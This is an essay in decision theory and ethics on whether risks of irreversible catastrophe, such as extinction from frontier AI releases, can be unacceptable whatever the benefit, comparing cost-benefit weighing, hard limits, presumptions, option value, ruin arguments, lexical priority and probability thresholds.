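# Catastrophic and irreversible risks that no benefit can justify, and how risk frameworks can rule them out

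## What it means to call a risk unacceptable whatever the benefit

Most decisions about dangerous activities weigh the possible harm against the expected benefit. A regulator does this when it licenses a chemical plant, and most people do it informally when they cross a road. Some philosophers, safety regulators and critics of the AI industry think a few risks, chiefly those of irreversible catastrophes, are unacceptable whatever the benefit. This claim can mean several things, and an objection that defeats one version often doesn't apply to another.

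In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) imagines a passenger in a taxi with two close family members. A canal bridge ahead has begun to lift for a ship, and the driver offers to jump the gap. Any sane passenger would refuse, because the jump would save only five minutes and has a 1% probability of a crash that kills all four people in the car.

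Häggström then compares the driver with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who in August 2025 was about to release the AI model GPT-5. He sees three differences. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability that a new AI model causes a catastrophe. Eight billion lives are at stake instead of four. And the driver at least asks his passengers, whereas Altman has asked almost none of the people he might endanger. Häggström thinks all three strengthen the case for restraint. This is less clear for the second, because the benefit grows along with the harm. A useful product for many millions of people is worth far more than five minutes in a taxi. Anyone defending the release will start with this point, and to see how far it can take them, we need to know how benefits are ordinarily weighed against risks.

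### How ordinary weighing works

In everyday speech a risk is a bad thing that may or may not happen. Safety professionals use the word more narrowly. As Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, explain, safety standards define risk by the probability of a harm together with its severity. Risk analysts often go further and multiply the two into a single number. This is an expected value: the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. With outcomes *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, probabilities *p* and values *v*, the formula is

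*p*(*x*₁)·*v*(*x*₁) + *p*(*x*₂)·*v*(*x*₂) + …

For the taxi, a 1% probability of four deaths gives 0.04 expected deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) traces the use of "risk" for this product to a 1975 American study of reactor safety, and this is now the word's standard technical meaning in many fields.

Cost-benefit analysis converts expected harm and expected gain into a common unit, usually money, and compares them. This requires putting a price on reducing the risk of death. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), used a benchmark of about £1 million per death prevented in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, its 2001 guide to how it makes decisions. The figure came from the appraisal of road schemes. HSE stresses that it is not the value society would put on a real person's life, and that reducing risks people particularly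 dread deserves a higher price.

Suppose that 200 workers in a factory each face a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of dying in an accident with an unguarded machine, for a total of 0.02 expected deaths a year. A guard that removes nine-tenths of the risk prevents 0.018 of them, which at HSE's benchmark is worth £18,000 a year. If the guard costs £10,000 a year, the factory should buy it. If it costs £60,000 a year, the factory should leave the machine as it is on a plain comparison of cost and benefit, although a regulator may give safety extra weight and require the guard unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

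By the same arithmetic, at £1 million per death, the taxi's 0.04 expected deaths come to £40,000, far too much to pay for five minutes. Ordinary weighing of risk against benefit is therefore enough to rule out the jump, so the case does not show that some risks are unacceptable whatever the benefit. To test that claim, we have to increase the benefit and see whether the jump is still unacceptable.

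If a framework only weighs risks against benefits, a large enough benefit can justify any probability of any harm that has a finite value. HSE objects to criteria of this kind because they put no upper bound on risk. Ziosi and colleagues make a more practical objection, that cost-benefit analysis works poorly when uncertainty is great and harms are hard to quantify. Both problems are common with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems.

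Safety-critical industries therefore often add a risk acceptance criterion, a rule set in advance for how much risk of a given harm is too much. Under American aviation guidance, for instance, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that a company that has already built something has a strong incentive to decide that whatever risk it found is acceptable, which is a good reason to set the rule beforehand. AI researchers have begun to borrow the vocabulary. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, notes that many risk frameworks would class a 10% probability of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable".

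### Three rules behind one phrase

Calling a risk "intolerable" or "unacceptable" does not settle whether a very large benefit could justify it. Within a few paragraphs, HSE's guide could support three different rules, which cannot all be right about the same case.

One passage refers to consequences that are "too extreme, however small the likelihood". Read literally, this is an absolute ban on every act that has any chance of causing the named harm. Another passage describes regulators who set a maximum level of risk for every individual and hold anything above it "unacceptable whatever the benefits". This is a hard limit. It allows some probability of the harm, but no benefit can justify raising the maximum. A third passage, which accompanies HSE's division of risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable regions, rules out activities in the unacceptable region unless there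 are "exceptional reasons" to keep them. This is only a presumption, which forbids an activity by default but allows it when the reasons are strong enough.

Three variations on the taxi ride show how the rules can give different verdicts. Here, the hard limit forbids any probability above 1 in 10,000 of killing everyone in the car, and the presumption forbids the same risks unless someone can give an exceptional reason. In the first variation, which comes from Häggström, a harmless-looking traffic manoeuvre has a 10⁻³⁰ probability of causing a fatal crash. In the second, the passenger will lose a £1 million contract by arriving five minutes late. In the third, a passenger is bleeding to death and will survive only if the taxi reaches the hospital without delay.

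| What the driver proposes | Ordinary weighing | Absolute ban | Hard limit | Presumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manoeuvre with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of killing everyone, to save five minutes | Allow | Refuse | Allow | Allow |
| Bridge jump at 1%, to save five minutes | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Bridge jump at 1%, to save a £1 million contract | Allow | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Bridge jump at 1%, to save a dying passenger | Allow | Refuse | Refuse | Allow |

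The manoeuvre is a problem for the absolute ban, because a rule that forbids it would also forbid nearly everything else. Häggström would not object to it, since he runs a far greater risk of death every time he crosses a street.

The contract is a problem for ordinary weighing, which favours jumping unless a life is valued at more than £25 million. Many people will feel that a contract is the wrong kind of reason to gamble with four lives, and both the hard limit and the presumption are consistent with that feeling.

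The hard limit and the presumption give different answers in the case of the dying passenger. The hard limit accepts one almost certain death to avoid 0.04 expected deaths, which looks perverse. The presumption gets the case right, but it is only as strong as its list of exceptions. If "exceptional reasons" means a short list of reasons written down beforehand, such as an immediate threat to life, the presumption still constrains decisions. If it means any sufficiently large benefit, the rule becomes ordinary weighing with a higher threshold, and a developer who promises to cure all diseases will easily meet it.

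A fixed limit on risk can still depend on the expected benefit. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Häggström discusses, proposed the name "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of human extinction from AI that a person would accept, and put his own at 2%. He accepts as much as 2% because AI might rescue humanity from other dangers, so a bigger expected benefit would seem to justify a higher limit. Koessler and colleagues likewise treat benefits as the key consideration in deciding what level of risk is acceptable. There may be nothing wrong with setting a threshold this way, but it does not make a risk unacceptable whatever the benefit, even if a company sticks firmly to the figure afterwards.

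A risk limit also needs to specify whether it applies to each model release or to all releases together. Häggström warns that someone who accepts a 2% risk for GPT-5 would presumably accept it again for GPT-6, and for every new model from every competitor. If each release carried an independent 2% chance of ending humanity, extinction would be more likely than survival after 35 releases.

### Two grounds for refusing to weigh

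Judging by the example of the dying passenger, a hard limit is difficult to defend for ordinary dangers, even fatal ones. Anyone who wants such a limit for catastrophes has to explain what makes them different. Two answers are common, and people often fail to distinguish them.

One reason to call a risk unacceptable whatever the benefit is that the harm is too extreme or cannot be undone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates what expected value leaves out by comparing a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies with a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die. The expected deaths are 0.001 and 0.0005, so if all deaths count equally, anyone who follows expected value must choose the chance of fifty deaths. Someone who takes special care to avoid disasters might reasonably prefer the other option, but the theory does not allow that preference.

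In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) explains why the preference might be more than squeamishness. The usual argument for following expected value is that luck evens out over many cases. If a region would have an expected 300 road deaths a year with compulsory seat belts and 400 with optional ones, the compulsory rule will almost certainly save about 100 lives every year. Hansson points out, however, that nothing evens out a nuclear war or an ecological threat to human life itself. This is a serious argument, but it only removes one reason for relying on expected value in such cases. It doesn't show what to rely on instead, let alone that we should refuse every benefit.

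The other ground is how the risk and the benefit are distributed. Hansson's example is a polluting factory in Sweden whose economic advantages to the whole population outweigh the total health risk, so it passes a cost-benefit analysis. But the people who live next door bear all of the health risk and receive only a small share of the money. In the taxi example, too, the calculation that favoured the jump for the sake of the contract left out that one passenger would receive the £1 million while the driver and two relatives shared the danger. Critics of AI companies make the same complaint about risks and gains on a much larger scale.

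Hansson's remedy is that nobody should be exposed to a risk unless it belongs to a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. This rule is demanding, but benefits still count if they reach the people at risk. The complaint about distribution therefore supports a narrower claim, closer to "unacceptable whatever the benefit to somebody else".

Each ground needs its own argument, because either can hold without the other. The Swedish factory's risk is unfair to its neighbours but not catastrophic. A gamble with human extinction in which all eight billion people had an equal share of the winnings would not be exploitation, but it might still be monstrous. The remedies also differ, since compensation or a share in the profits may satisfy the factory's neighbours but does nothing about a harm that would leave nobody to compensate.

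The opposing view starts from the fact that every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building AI far beyond human ability to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and notes that 170,000 people die every day as things are. If a dangerous technology could save many of those people, refusing to weigh its benefits can also lead to deaths, as the hard limit does in the case of the bleeding passenger.

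In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom, Häggström is alarmed by Bostrom's conclusion but agrees that one should consider the pros and cons of any action. He objects that Bostrom's calculation ignores much of what people care about, and that Bostrom never mentions their consent. Häggström would not give every person on Earth a veto, because that would amount to a blanket prohibition, but he asks that a solid majority of the world's population agree before anyone takes such a step.

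## What makes a harm catastrophic, irreversible or impossible to compensate

People who would refuse a catastrophic risk whatever the benefit usually give one of four reasons: the harm would be very large, it would be permanent, nobody could be compensated for it, or nobody could carry on afterwards. Each is a good reason to give the harm more weight, but it is much harder to show that any of them justifies refusing to weigh it against benefits at all.

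### Size

In 1984 the British philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to think the opposite.

With eight billion people alive, the first gap is 7.92 billion deaths and the second is 80 million, so Parfit's view must rest on what happens afterwards rather than on the number killed. Survivors of the first war could rebuild and have descendants, but nobody would live after the second. Bostrom's conservative estimate is that 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth, more than a million times the present population. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of extinction amounts to 8,000 expected deaths if we count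 only people now alive, and 10 billion if we count everyone who might have followed.

Parfit was right about what most people think. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked British participants to make a similar comparison, with 80% killed instead of 99%. Among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order, only 23% thought the step from 80% killed to everyone killed was the larger one. The share rose to 50% when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they described a very long future that was better than today in every way. Evidently, many people don't consider the loss of future generations unless prompted.

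Philosophers disagree about whether those generations should count. Many utilitarians say they should, because they think happy lives make the world better. Contractualists, who follow T. M. Scanlon, ask whether any individual could reasonably object to the principle behind an act. In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) considers the objections that extinction would prevent millions of births, end civilisation and rational life, make existing people suffer or die, and cause psychological trauma. She thinks a contractualist can accept only the last two. On this view, a person who never exists bears no burden and so cannot object.

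Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply that a person's interests include receiving benefits as well as avoiding burdens. Drawing on Parfit's last paper, they argue that a good life is good for the person who has it, even if never existing would not have been worse for that person. They add that the claims of possible people need not be equivalent to those of people already alive. This is their answer to the objection that, because almost everything we do affects who will be born, we would constantly be wronging people who never came to exist.

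This dispute affects how much worse extinction is than a catastrophe that a few people survive. If only the people killed matter, a limit that covered extinction but ignored the death of 99% of humanity would be arbitrary. But neither side has shown that extinction is too bad to weigh against benefits. Eight billion lives and 10¹⁶ lives are both finite, and if future people count, so do benefits to them. If a new technology carries a one-in-a-million risk of extinction but lowers the extinction risk from other causes by two in a million, counting future generations strengthens the case for it.

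Scanlon's theory gives a reason to refuse some trades. It considers only the objections of individuals, so nobody can add up millions of small conveniences to outweigh one person's death. This might rule out risking eight billion lives for a slightly better product. However, the reason does not depend on how many people are at risk, and it does not obviously apply when those people could themselves gain many years of life.

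The public doesn't treat extinction as a harm beyond all trade-offs. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that about two-thirds of American respondents thought extinction within a century would be bad. The median respondent in one American survey put its probability this century at 5%, but said it would have to reach 30% before prevention became society's highest priority. In another, participants ranked prevention sixth out of eight issues, below healthcare, education and law and order. Surveys can't settle whether preventing extinction should take absolute priority, but these don't support the claim that such a priority is common sense.

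### Irreversibility

Extinction is permanent, and several environmental laws and treaties single out irreversible harms for special care. People usually use "irreversible" to mean a serious harm that is impossible, or prohibitively expensive, to undo. Deciding which harms qualify is surprisingly difficult. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) points out that time runs in only one direction, so every loss is irreversible in some sense. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working will never get those hours back. Losing a wisdom tooth is also permanent, but nobody proposes a special principle to prevent it.

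Economists have found a reason to care about irreversibility apart from how much it adds to the size of a harm. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to preserve a redwood forest or open it to logging when nobody yet knew what the forest was worth. Claude Henry, in *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974), studied a similar choice about a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Their central point is that a decision we can't reverse also takes away our chance to use what we learn later.

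Suppose a government can earn £100 million by logging a forest this year or £80 million by logging it next year. Left standing, the forest is equally likely to be worth £150 million or £30 million, and a survey will reveal which before next year's decision.

| Plan | Forest worth £150m | Forest worth £30m | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log now | £100m | £100m | £100m |
| Never log | £150m | £30m | £90m |
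| Wait for the survey, then decide | £150m | £80m | £115m |

Waiting is better than either option in the first two rows, because the government can keep the forest if it proves valuable and log it if it doesn't. An official who compares only those two rows will log the forest. The £25 million difference between the last two rows is the quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible action. Henry proved that decision-makers who replace uncertain values with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they are not averse to risk.

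Option value puts a price on irreversibility, and a large enough benefit can exceed it. If a temporary rise in timber prices made immediate logging worth £120 million, with the other figures unchanged, the government should log at once. The same is true if there were no survey, since the government would then learn nothing by waiting. Option value can therefore justify delaying a dangerous technology while research is clarifying the danger, and the delay could be long when humanity's whole future is at risk. It cannot justify a permanent ban, because we keep an option open in case someone later wants to use it.

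Precautions, including delay, can also cause irreversible losses. In Sunstein's example of climate policy, a country that burns less coal may rely more on nuclear power, which also has irreversible dangers, and it will never recover the money it spends on the change. Deaths that occur while a life-saving technology is on hold are irreversible too, which was Bostrom's objection to refusing to weigh benefits. When there are irreversible losses on both sides, we have to compare them.

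Sunstein does give one argument for a fixed rule, which is that regulators who expect to face lobbying, or to be short-sighted, may do better to bind themselves in advance. In a 1989 case about an American environmental law, the judge Stephen Breyer observed that officials are instinctively reluctant to tear down a large project once it is built, so the decision that matters may come long before any damage. These are good reasons to set a hard limit early, but they concern the weaknesses of decision-makers and would also apply to many reversible harms.

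### Compensation

We often allow people to impose risks on others as long as they pay for any damage. Suppose blasting at a quarry would earn the owner £5,000 but has a 10% chance of cracking a neighbour's walls, which would cost £20,000 to repair. The expected repair bill is £2,000, so the owner gains on average even if he has to pay for any repairs. The neighbour ends up with sound walls either way. If the expected damage were greater than the profit, the owner would have no reason to blast.

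Compensation works only when money can repair the loss. Sunstein (2018) explains in *Irreparability as Irreversibility* that a loss can be irreparable because nothing will restore what was there before, or because whatever can be done is not enough. His earlier paper describes some losses, such as the extinction of a species, as incommensurable with money, meaning that they differ in kind from anything money could buy. Sunstein adds that this doesn't make them infinitely valuable. Parents don't regard a child as equivalent to any sum of money, yet they take some precautions for their children and not others.

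In 1987 the US Supreme Court accepted that environmental injury "can seldom be adequately remedied by money damages", but it refused to presume that judges should halt a project whenever an agency had failed to assess the environmental effects properly. Judges still had to balance the harms on each side. The difficulty of compensation counted in favour of halting a project but did not require it, although the Court expected the balance usually to favour the environment when injury was likely.

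Death is an even clearer case of a harm that cannot be compensated, because a court can award money to the victim's family but can do nothing for the victim. We still build roads, knowing that some of the people who use them will die. We would have to close the roads if we refused every risk of a harm for which the victim could never be compensated.

After an extinction, nobody would be left to pay or be paid, so anyone who wants to impose such a risk must justify it beforehand. Just as employers pay higher wages for dangerous work, a developer could in principle pay people in advance or give them a share of the benefits, as Hansson's idea of a fair system of risk-taking would suggest. But such a payment would do nothing for people not yet born, and those who received it might never have agreed to the risk. The impossibility of compensating people afterwards therefore removes the most familiar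 excuse for endangering them, though it doesn't establish what probability of extinction would be too high.

### Ruin

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) makes the boldest case for refusing to trade the risk of ruin for any benefit. Ruin is a loss after which no further choices or recoveries are possible. The standard example is a gambler who loses everything and has to leave the table. Mathematically, ruin is an absorbing barrier, which means that a process that reaches it stops there, however promising its future was.

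Averages can be badly misleading in such cases. Suppose a player stakes everything on each round of a game, with a 95% chance of gaining 20% and a 5% chance of losing it all. The expected gain is 14% per round, so a player who starts with £100 has an expected fortune of about £70,000 after 50 rounds. But the chance of surviving all 50 rounds is only about 8%. The average is high because the few survivors have more than £900,000 each, while the other 92% of players have nothing. A large group of players could pool their winnings and take about £70,000 each, but humanity is like a single player, with no one to pool with.

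Taleb and colleagues conclude that cost-benefit analysis doesn't apply to ruin on a global scale. Because the loss is permanent, they treat it as infinite, so even a tiny probability of it outweighs any finite gain. Avoiding ruin would then have lexical priority, meaning that no other benefit, however large, could make up for ruin. They apply this reasoning only to harms that can spread through a whole system. In their view, genetically modified crops could cause such harm, but small-scale nuclear power could not.

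Treating ruin as an infinite loss is hard to defend. Humanity will not last forever even if it avoids every man-made catastrophe, so its potential loss is vast but finite. If the loss were infinite, a technology that risked ruin but slightly reduced some other risk of ruin would have both infinite expected harm and infinite expected benefit, and weighing them would give no answer. Taleb and colleagues are suspicious of such technologies because attempts to remove one threat often create new ones. They compare the argument that genetically modified crops will prevent famine to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. Their suspicion may often be justified, but it needs evidence about the specific technology.

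Their argument about repetition is better, and it doesn't require an infinite cost. If each exposure carries an independent probability *p* of ruin, the chance of surviving *n* exposures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Häggström's warning about AI releases follows from this formula. At a 2% risk per release, the chance of survival drops below 50% between the 34th release (0.98³⁴ ≈ 0.503) and the 35th (0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.493). At a lower risk, it takes more releases to drop below 50%.

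| Risk of extinction per release | Releases until extinction is more likely than survival | Chance of surviving 100 releases |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 13% |
| 1% | 69 | 37% |
| 0.1% | 693 | 90% |
| 0.01% | 6,932 | 99% |

These figures assume that the risk is the same for every release and that the risks are independent. If the risk instead halved with every release, from 2% to 1% to 0.5% and so on, the total would never exceed 4%, however many releases there were. The risks would not be independent if, for example, there were a 2% chance that every model of a certain kind is deadly and a 98% chance that all of them are safe. The first release would then show which is true, and the next 34 would add no risk. AI probably falls somewhere between this case and full independence. Later models are also more capable than earlier ones, so one harmless release is only weak evidence that the next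 will be safe. Taleb and colleagues similarly point out that nobody considers Russian roulette safe just because the last player survived.

A 2% risk taken once remains a 2% risk, but it is difficult to take such a risk only once, because the same commercial reasons will apply to the next release and to every competitor. To keep the total risk at 2% over 100 releases, each release could carry a risk of no more than about 1 in 5,000. Someone who means to gamble only once should therefore be willing to accept a limit on the combined risk of all releases by every developer. Treating the risk as a single gamble also weakens any argument for it based on expected value, because good and bad outcomes can't average out in one gamble.

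A limit on combined risk comes much closer to refusing all trades than a rule based on a harm's size, irreversibility or lack of compensation. Higher profits or better products can't justify exceeding the limit, because they don't improve humanity's chance of survival, but a reduction in some other risk of extinction could. Suppose that other dangers carry a 1% chance of extinction every decade, and that a new technology would remove them all but has a 5% chance of causing extinction itself. The chance of surviving a century is about 90% without the technology and 95% with it, so someone who cared only about avoiding extinction should accept the gamble. They should still ask whether it has to happen now, because if twenty years of research would cut the technology's own risk from 5% to 1%, waiting would raise the chance of surviving the century to about 97%.

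## Absolute bans and the problem of very small probabilities

Taleb and colleagues ranked avoiding ruin above every other good, a position that moral philosophers have debated for decades, usually using examples with much smaller stakes. The standard example compares one death with many mild headaches. Some people think that no number of headaches, not even a trillion, could be as bad as the death. On this view, in the terms of Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority*, the duty not to kill is lexically prior to the duty not to cause headaches, because breaking the first once is worse than breaking the second any number of times.

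*Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) collects other claims of this kind. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish someone for a crime they did not commit. Cardinal Newman thought a single venial sin was worse than any amount of worldly suffering. Such views are clear enough when we know what an act will lead to, but they run into difficulty when it only might lead to the forbidden result, as is nearly always the case with catastrophes.

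### Lexical priority and the continuity axiom

The name refers to the way a dictionary orders words, by their first letter and then by later letters only to break ties. We can rank outcomes in the same way by giving each one a pair of numbers (*c*, *v*). Here *c* is −1 if humanity goes extinct and 0 if it doesn't, and *v* is the value of everything else. Then (*c*₁, *v*₁) ranks above (*c*₂, *v*₂) if

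*c*₁ > *c*₂, or *c*₁ = *c*₂ and *v*₁ > *v*₂.

For a risky option, we take the expected value of each number separately and compare the resulting pairs by the same rule.

This ranking breaks an axiom of expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. The continuity axiom applies to any three outcomes where A is better than B and B is better than C. It requires that some gamble between A and C be exactly as good as B. Let A be a world with a valuable new medicine, (0, 100), B the world as it is, (0, 0), and C extinction, (−1, 0). A gamble that leads to A with probability *p*, and otherwise to C, has the value

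(−(1 − *p*), 100*p*).

If *p* is even slightly below 1, the first number is negative and the gamble is worse than B. If *p* is exactly 1, the gamble is just A, which is better than B. No value of *p* makes the gamble and B equal, and this would be true even if the medicine were a million times more valuable.

Defenders of lexical priority can reply that the continuity axiom is wrong. Martin Smith notes that many people would never risk a severe harm for a minor benefit, whatever the odds, and Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, is also willing to give up continuity. A theory can drop it and keep the other standard axioms, so lexical priority is at least consistent. Pairs of numbers also work better than the infinite loss that Taleb and colleagues assigned to ruin. Suppose a doctor must choose between three cures whose chances of killing the patient are 20%, 1% and 1 in 100 million.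 If death is infinitely bad, all three have the same infinitely bad expected value. With pairs, the last cure is best.

Still, the axiom fits how people behave, even when lives are at stake. Most of us would drive a short distance to buy painkillers for a friend with a headache, although we know the drive could kill somebody. Anyone who approves of that drive accepts some risk of death to relieve a headache.

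### Why a complete ban leads to paralysis

Huemer describes three ways to apply lexical priority to risky acts: forbid any act that has some chance of causing the harm, forbid only acts that are certain to cause it, or forbid acts whose probability of causing it exceeds a threshold.

An absolute ban forbids any action that has any chance of causing the harm. Häggström estimates that whenever he crosses a street, the probability of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe is greater than 10⁻³⁰. Wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo in 1914, for example, helped to start the First World War. An absolute ban on risking a global catastrophe would therefore forbid crossing the street, and it would also forbid staying at home, which has some tiny chance of contributing to a catastrophe too. A rule that forbids every option can't help anyone choose between them. A general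 right not to be exposed to risk, of the kind Hansson discusses, has the same problem unless it comes with exceptions.

A lexical ranking is slightly more useful, because it picks out the option with the lowest probability of catastrophe. But it treats the difference between a probability of 2 × 10⁻³⁰ and one of 10⁻³⁰ as more important than everything else in a person's life. Huemer illustrates the problem with the view that producing one artistic masterpiece is better than greatly improving the lives of any number of poor people. On that view, all charitable donations should go to art, because paying almost anyone to paint has some chance of producing a masterpiece. By the same reasoning, a government that gave lexical priority to preventing extinction would fund hospitals and schools only where they helped prevent it.

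Banning only actions that are certain to cause harm avoids paralysis but makes the ban pointless. Hardly anything is certain beforehand, so a developer with a 99.9% chance of causing extinction could still go ahead if the benefits were large enough.

### Bans that begin at a threshold

The natural fix is to apply the ban only above a chosen probability, which turns the absolute ban into a hard limit. Häggström does this when he says we can draw a line somewhere above 10⁻³⁰.

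Any probability threshold for a ban looks arbitrary. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, asks how there could be nothing wrong with a 27% chance of breaking a promise if a 28% chance is strictly forbidden. Almost everyone would accept a drive with a one-in-a-billion chance of hitting a pedestrian and condemn one with a one-in-ten chance, but as the encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* points out, nobody has found a credible way to derive the probability at which the drive becomes unacceptable. Speed limits are arbitrary in the same sense, yet we can know that some are far too strict and others far too lax without knowing exactly which one is right.

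Jackson and Smith (2006) raise a more serious objection in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*. Two skiers are heading down a mountain, and each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people. A marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. His moral theory permits killing a would-be murderer but absolutely forbids killing someone who endangers others by accident, and he can't be sure whether either skier intends to kill.

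Suppose the theory allows a shot if the chance that its target is innocent is below 5%, and that this chance is 4% for each skier, independently of the other. The marksman may then shoot either one. But the probability that at least one of the two is innocent is

1 − 0.96² = 0.0784,

or 7.84%, so he apparently may not shoot both. If we try to escape by judging each shot separately, we have to imagine that he can hit both skiers with one bullet. That single shot carries a 7.84% risk and breaks the rule, while two shots with the same result do not.

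Huemer turns the objection into a general principle. If A is right whether or not we also do B, and B is right whether or not we also do A, then it must be right to do both. His main example is a criminal court. Suppose the threshold is a 5% chance of innocence, and judges are a thousand times more careful than it requires, convicting only when the chance is 1 in 20,000. After 1,026 such convictions, the chance that they have punished at least one innocent person is above 5%. After a million, they have probably punished about fifty. If the threshold applies to all the convictions together, a large country can't have criminal courts.

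It would also be unclear whose convictions to count. If every jury's decisions count, each trial makes the next conviction harder to justify. If jurors only have to consider their own past decisions, someone who once convicted a defendant with a 4% chance of innocence may need much stronger evidence than a fellow juror.

These are good reasons not to put a fixed limit on the combined risk of wrongful convictions, but they don't apply to extinction. Each wrongful conviction wrongs a different person, whereas extinction can happen only once and happens to everybody. Two research programmes that each carry an independent 4% risk of extinction together give every person alive a 7.84% chance of dying in the same event. If 5% is the most anyone should have to bear, it is reasonable to say that either programme may go ahead but not both. This doesn't violate Huemer's principle, because each programme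 is acceptable only if the other doesn't go ahead. But one developer may have to stop because of what another has done, and somebody would have to divide the limit between them.

### Replies that keep the threshold

Philosophers who want to keep a threshold for ordinary cases have tried to avoid adding up the risks. *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty* (Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, 2008) bases the prohibition on what each individual is entitled to object to. On this view, the marksman may shoot both skiers, because neither faces more than a 4% chance of being killed while innocent and so neither's complaint reaches the threshold.

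The drawback of this reply is that the number of victims no longer affects whether a risk crosses the threshold. Huemer imagines a soldier who can end a war in two ways, under a rule that forbids exposing any innocent person to more than a 10% risk of death. He can shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or he can let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing its million innocent inhabitants. Each inhabitant of the ten cities faces only a 10% risk, so under the rule he should destroy a city. Likewise, a technology certain to kill 320 million people chosen at random from the world's population would not cross a 5% threshold, because each person's risk would be 4%.

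In any case, the reply doesn't work for extinction. The skiers are different people, but two programmes that might end humanity threaten the same people, so each person faces the full combined risk of 7.84%.

Tarsney suggests judging every choice on its own. On his view, a marksman who kills both skiers with one bullet has still made two choices, since he could have spared either. He accepts the awkward consequence that if the only possible shot would kill both skiers, it is a single choice with a 7.84% risk, and the marksman must let twenty people die. The approach would have a worse consequence for extinction, because it would permit one release after another, each with a 2% risk, however large the combined risk became.

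### Putting a ceiling on the benefits

Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological absolutism and risk*, defend absolute priorities using ordinary expected utility theory. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* explains, this approach puts a ceiling on the total value of lesser goods and makes the forbidden harm worse than that ceiling, but not infinitely bad. For example, each further headache avoided adds a little less value than the one before, and the total never reaches the value of a life.

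Applied to extinction, this produces a hard limit. Suppose that everything a technology could give us, apart from a lower risk of extinction, is worth at most 1 unit, and that extinction is worth −9,999. A technology that provides the greatest possible benefit, but causes extinction with probability *p*, has an expected value of

(1 − *p*)·1 − *p*·9,999 = 1 − 10,000*p*.

This is positive only if *p* is below 1 in 10,000, and no benefit can raise that limit. Smaller benefits justify only smaller risks, so a risk below the limit isn't automatically acceptable. The method also accounts for repetition. If earlier products have already achieved half of the possible value, later ones can add at most 0.5, which justifies a further risk of no more than 1 in 20,000.

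All of this satisfies the continuity axiom, because every number is finite, and it doesn't forbid crossing the street. Hawthorne, Isaacs and Littlejohn, in *Absolutism and its Limits*, also reject infinite weights as untenable and find ceilings more promising at first sight. But ceilings create other problems. If the ceiling covers lives saved, saving a person must count for less when we have already saved many others, which is hard to justify to that person. The theory also becomes extremely cautious near the ceiling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, for some number of lives, saving that many for certain must be better than a 99% chance of saving any larger number.

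The theory also gives no basis for choosing 9,999. I chose it to give a round answer, and a developer could just as easily choose 99, which would raise the limit to 1%. A ceiling on benefits shows that a consistent theory can include a hard limit, but not what that limit should be.

### When tiny probabilities decide everything

Without a ceiling, expected value has the opposite problem, because a tiny chance of extinction can dominate a decision. Some of Bostrom's estimates of humanity's future include the settlement of other galaxies and people who exist as computer programs. Häggström observes that, on the largest of these estimates, even a 10⁻³⁰ chance of extinction amounts to trillions of expected deaths. If crossing the street carried that chance, it would seem far worse than any war in history. Crossing might also prevent a catastrophe by luck, and the two possibilities may roughly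 cancel. But the decision would still depend on a guess about which is slightly more likely. Weighing risks against benefits in this way would leave someone almost as paralysed as obeying an absolute ban.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows how hard it is to avoid such conclusions. In its example, a dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives her ten years with probability 99.9%. She accepts, and he keeps making similar offers, each multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

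| Trades accepted | Years of happy life if the ticket works | Probability that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 90% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 0.005% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

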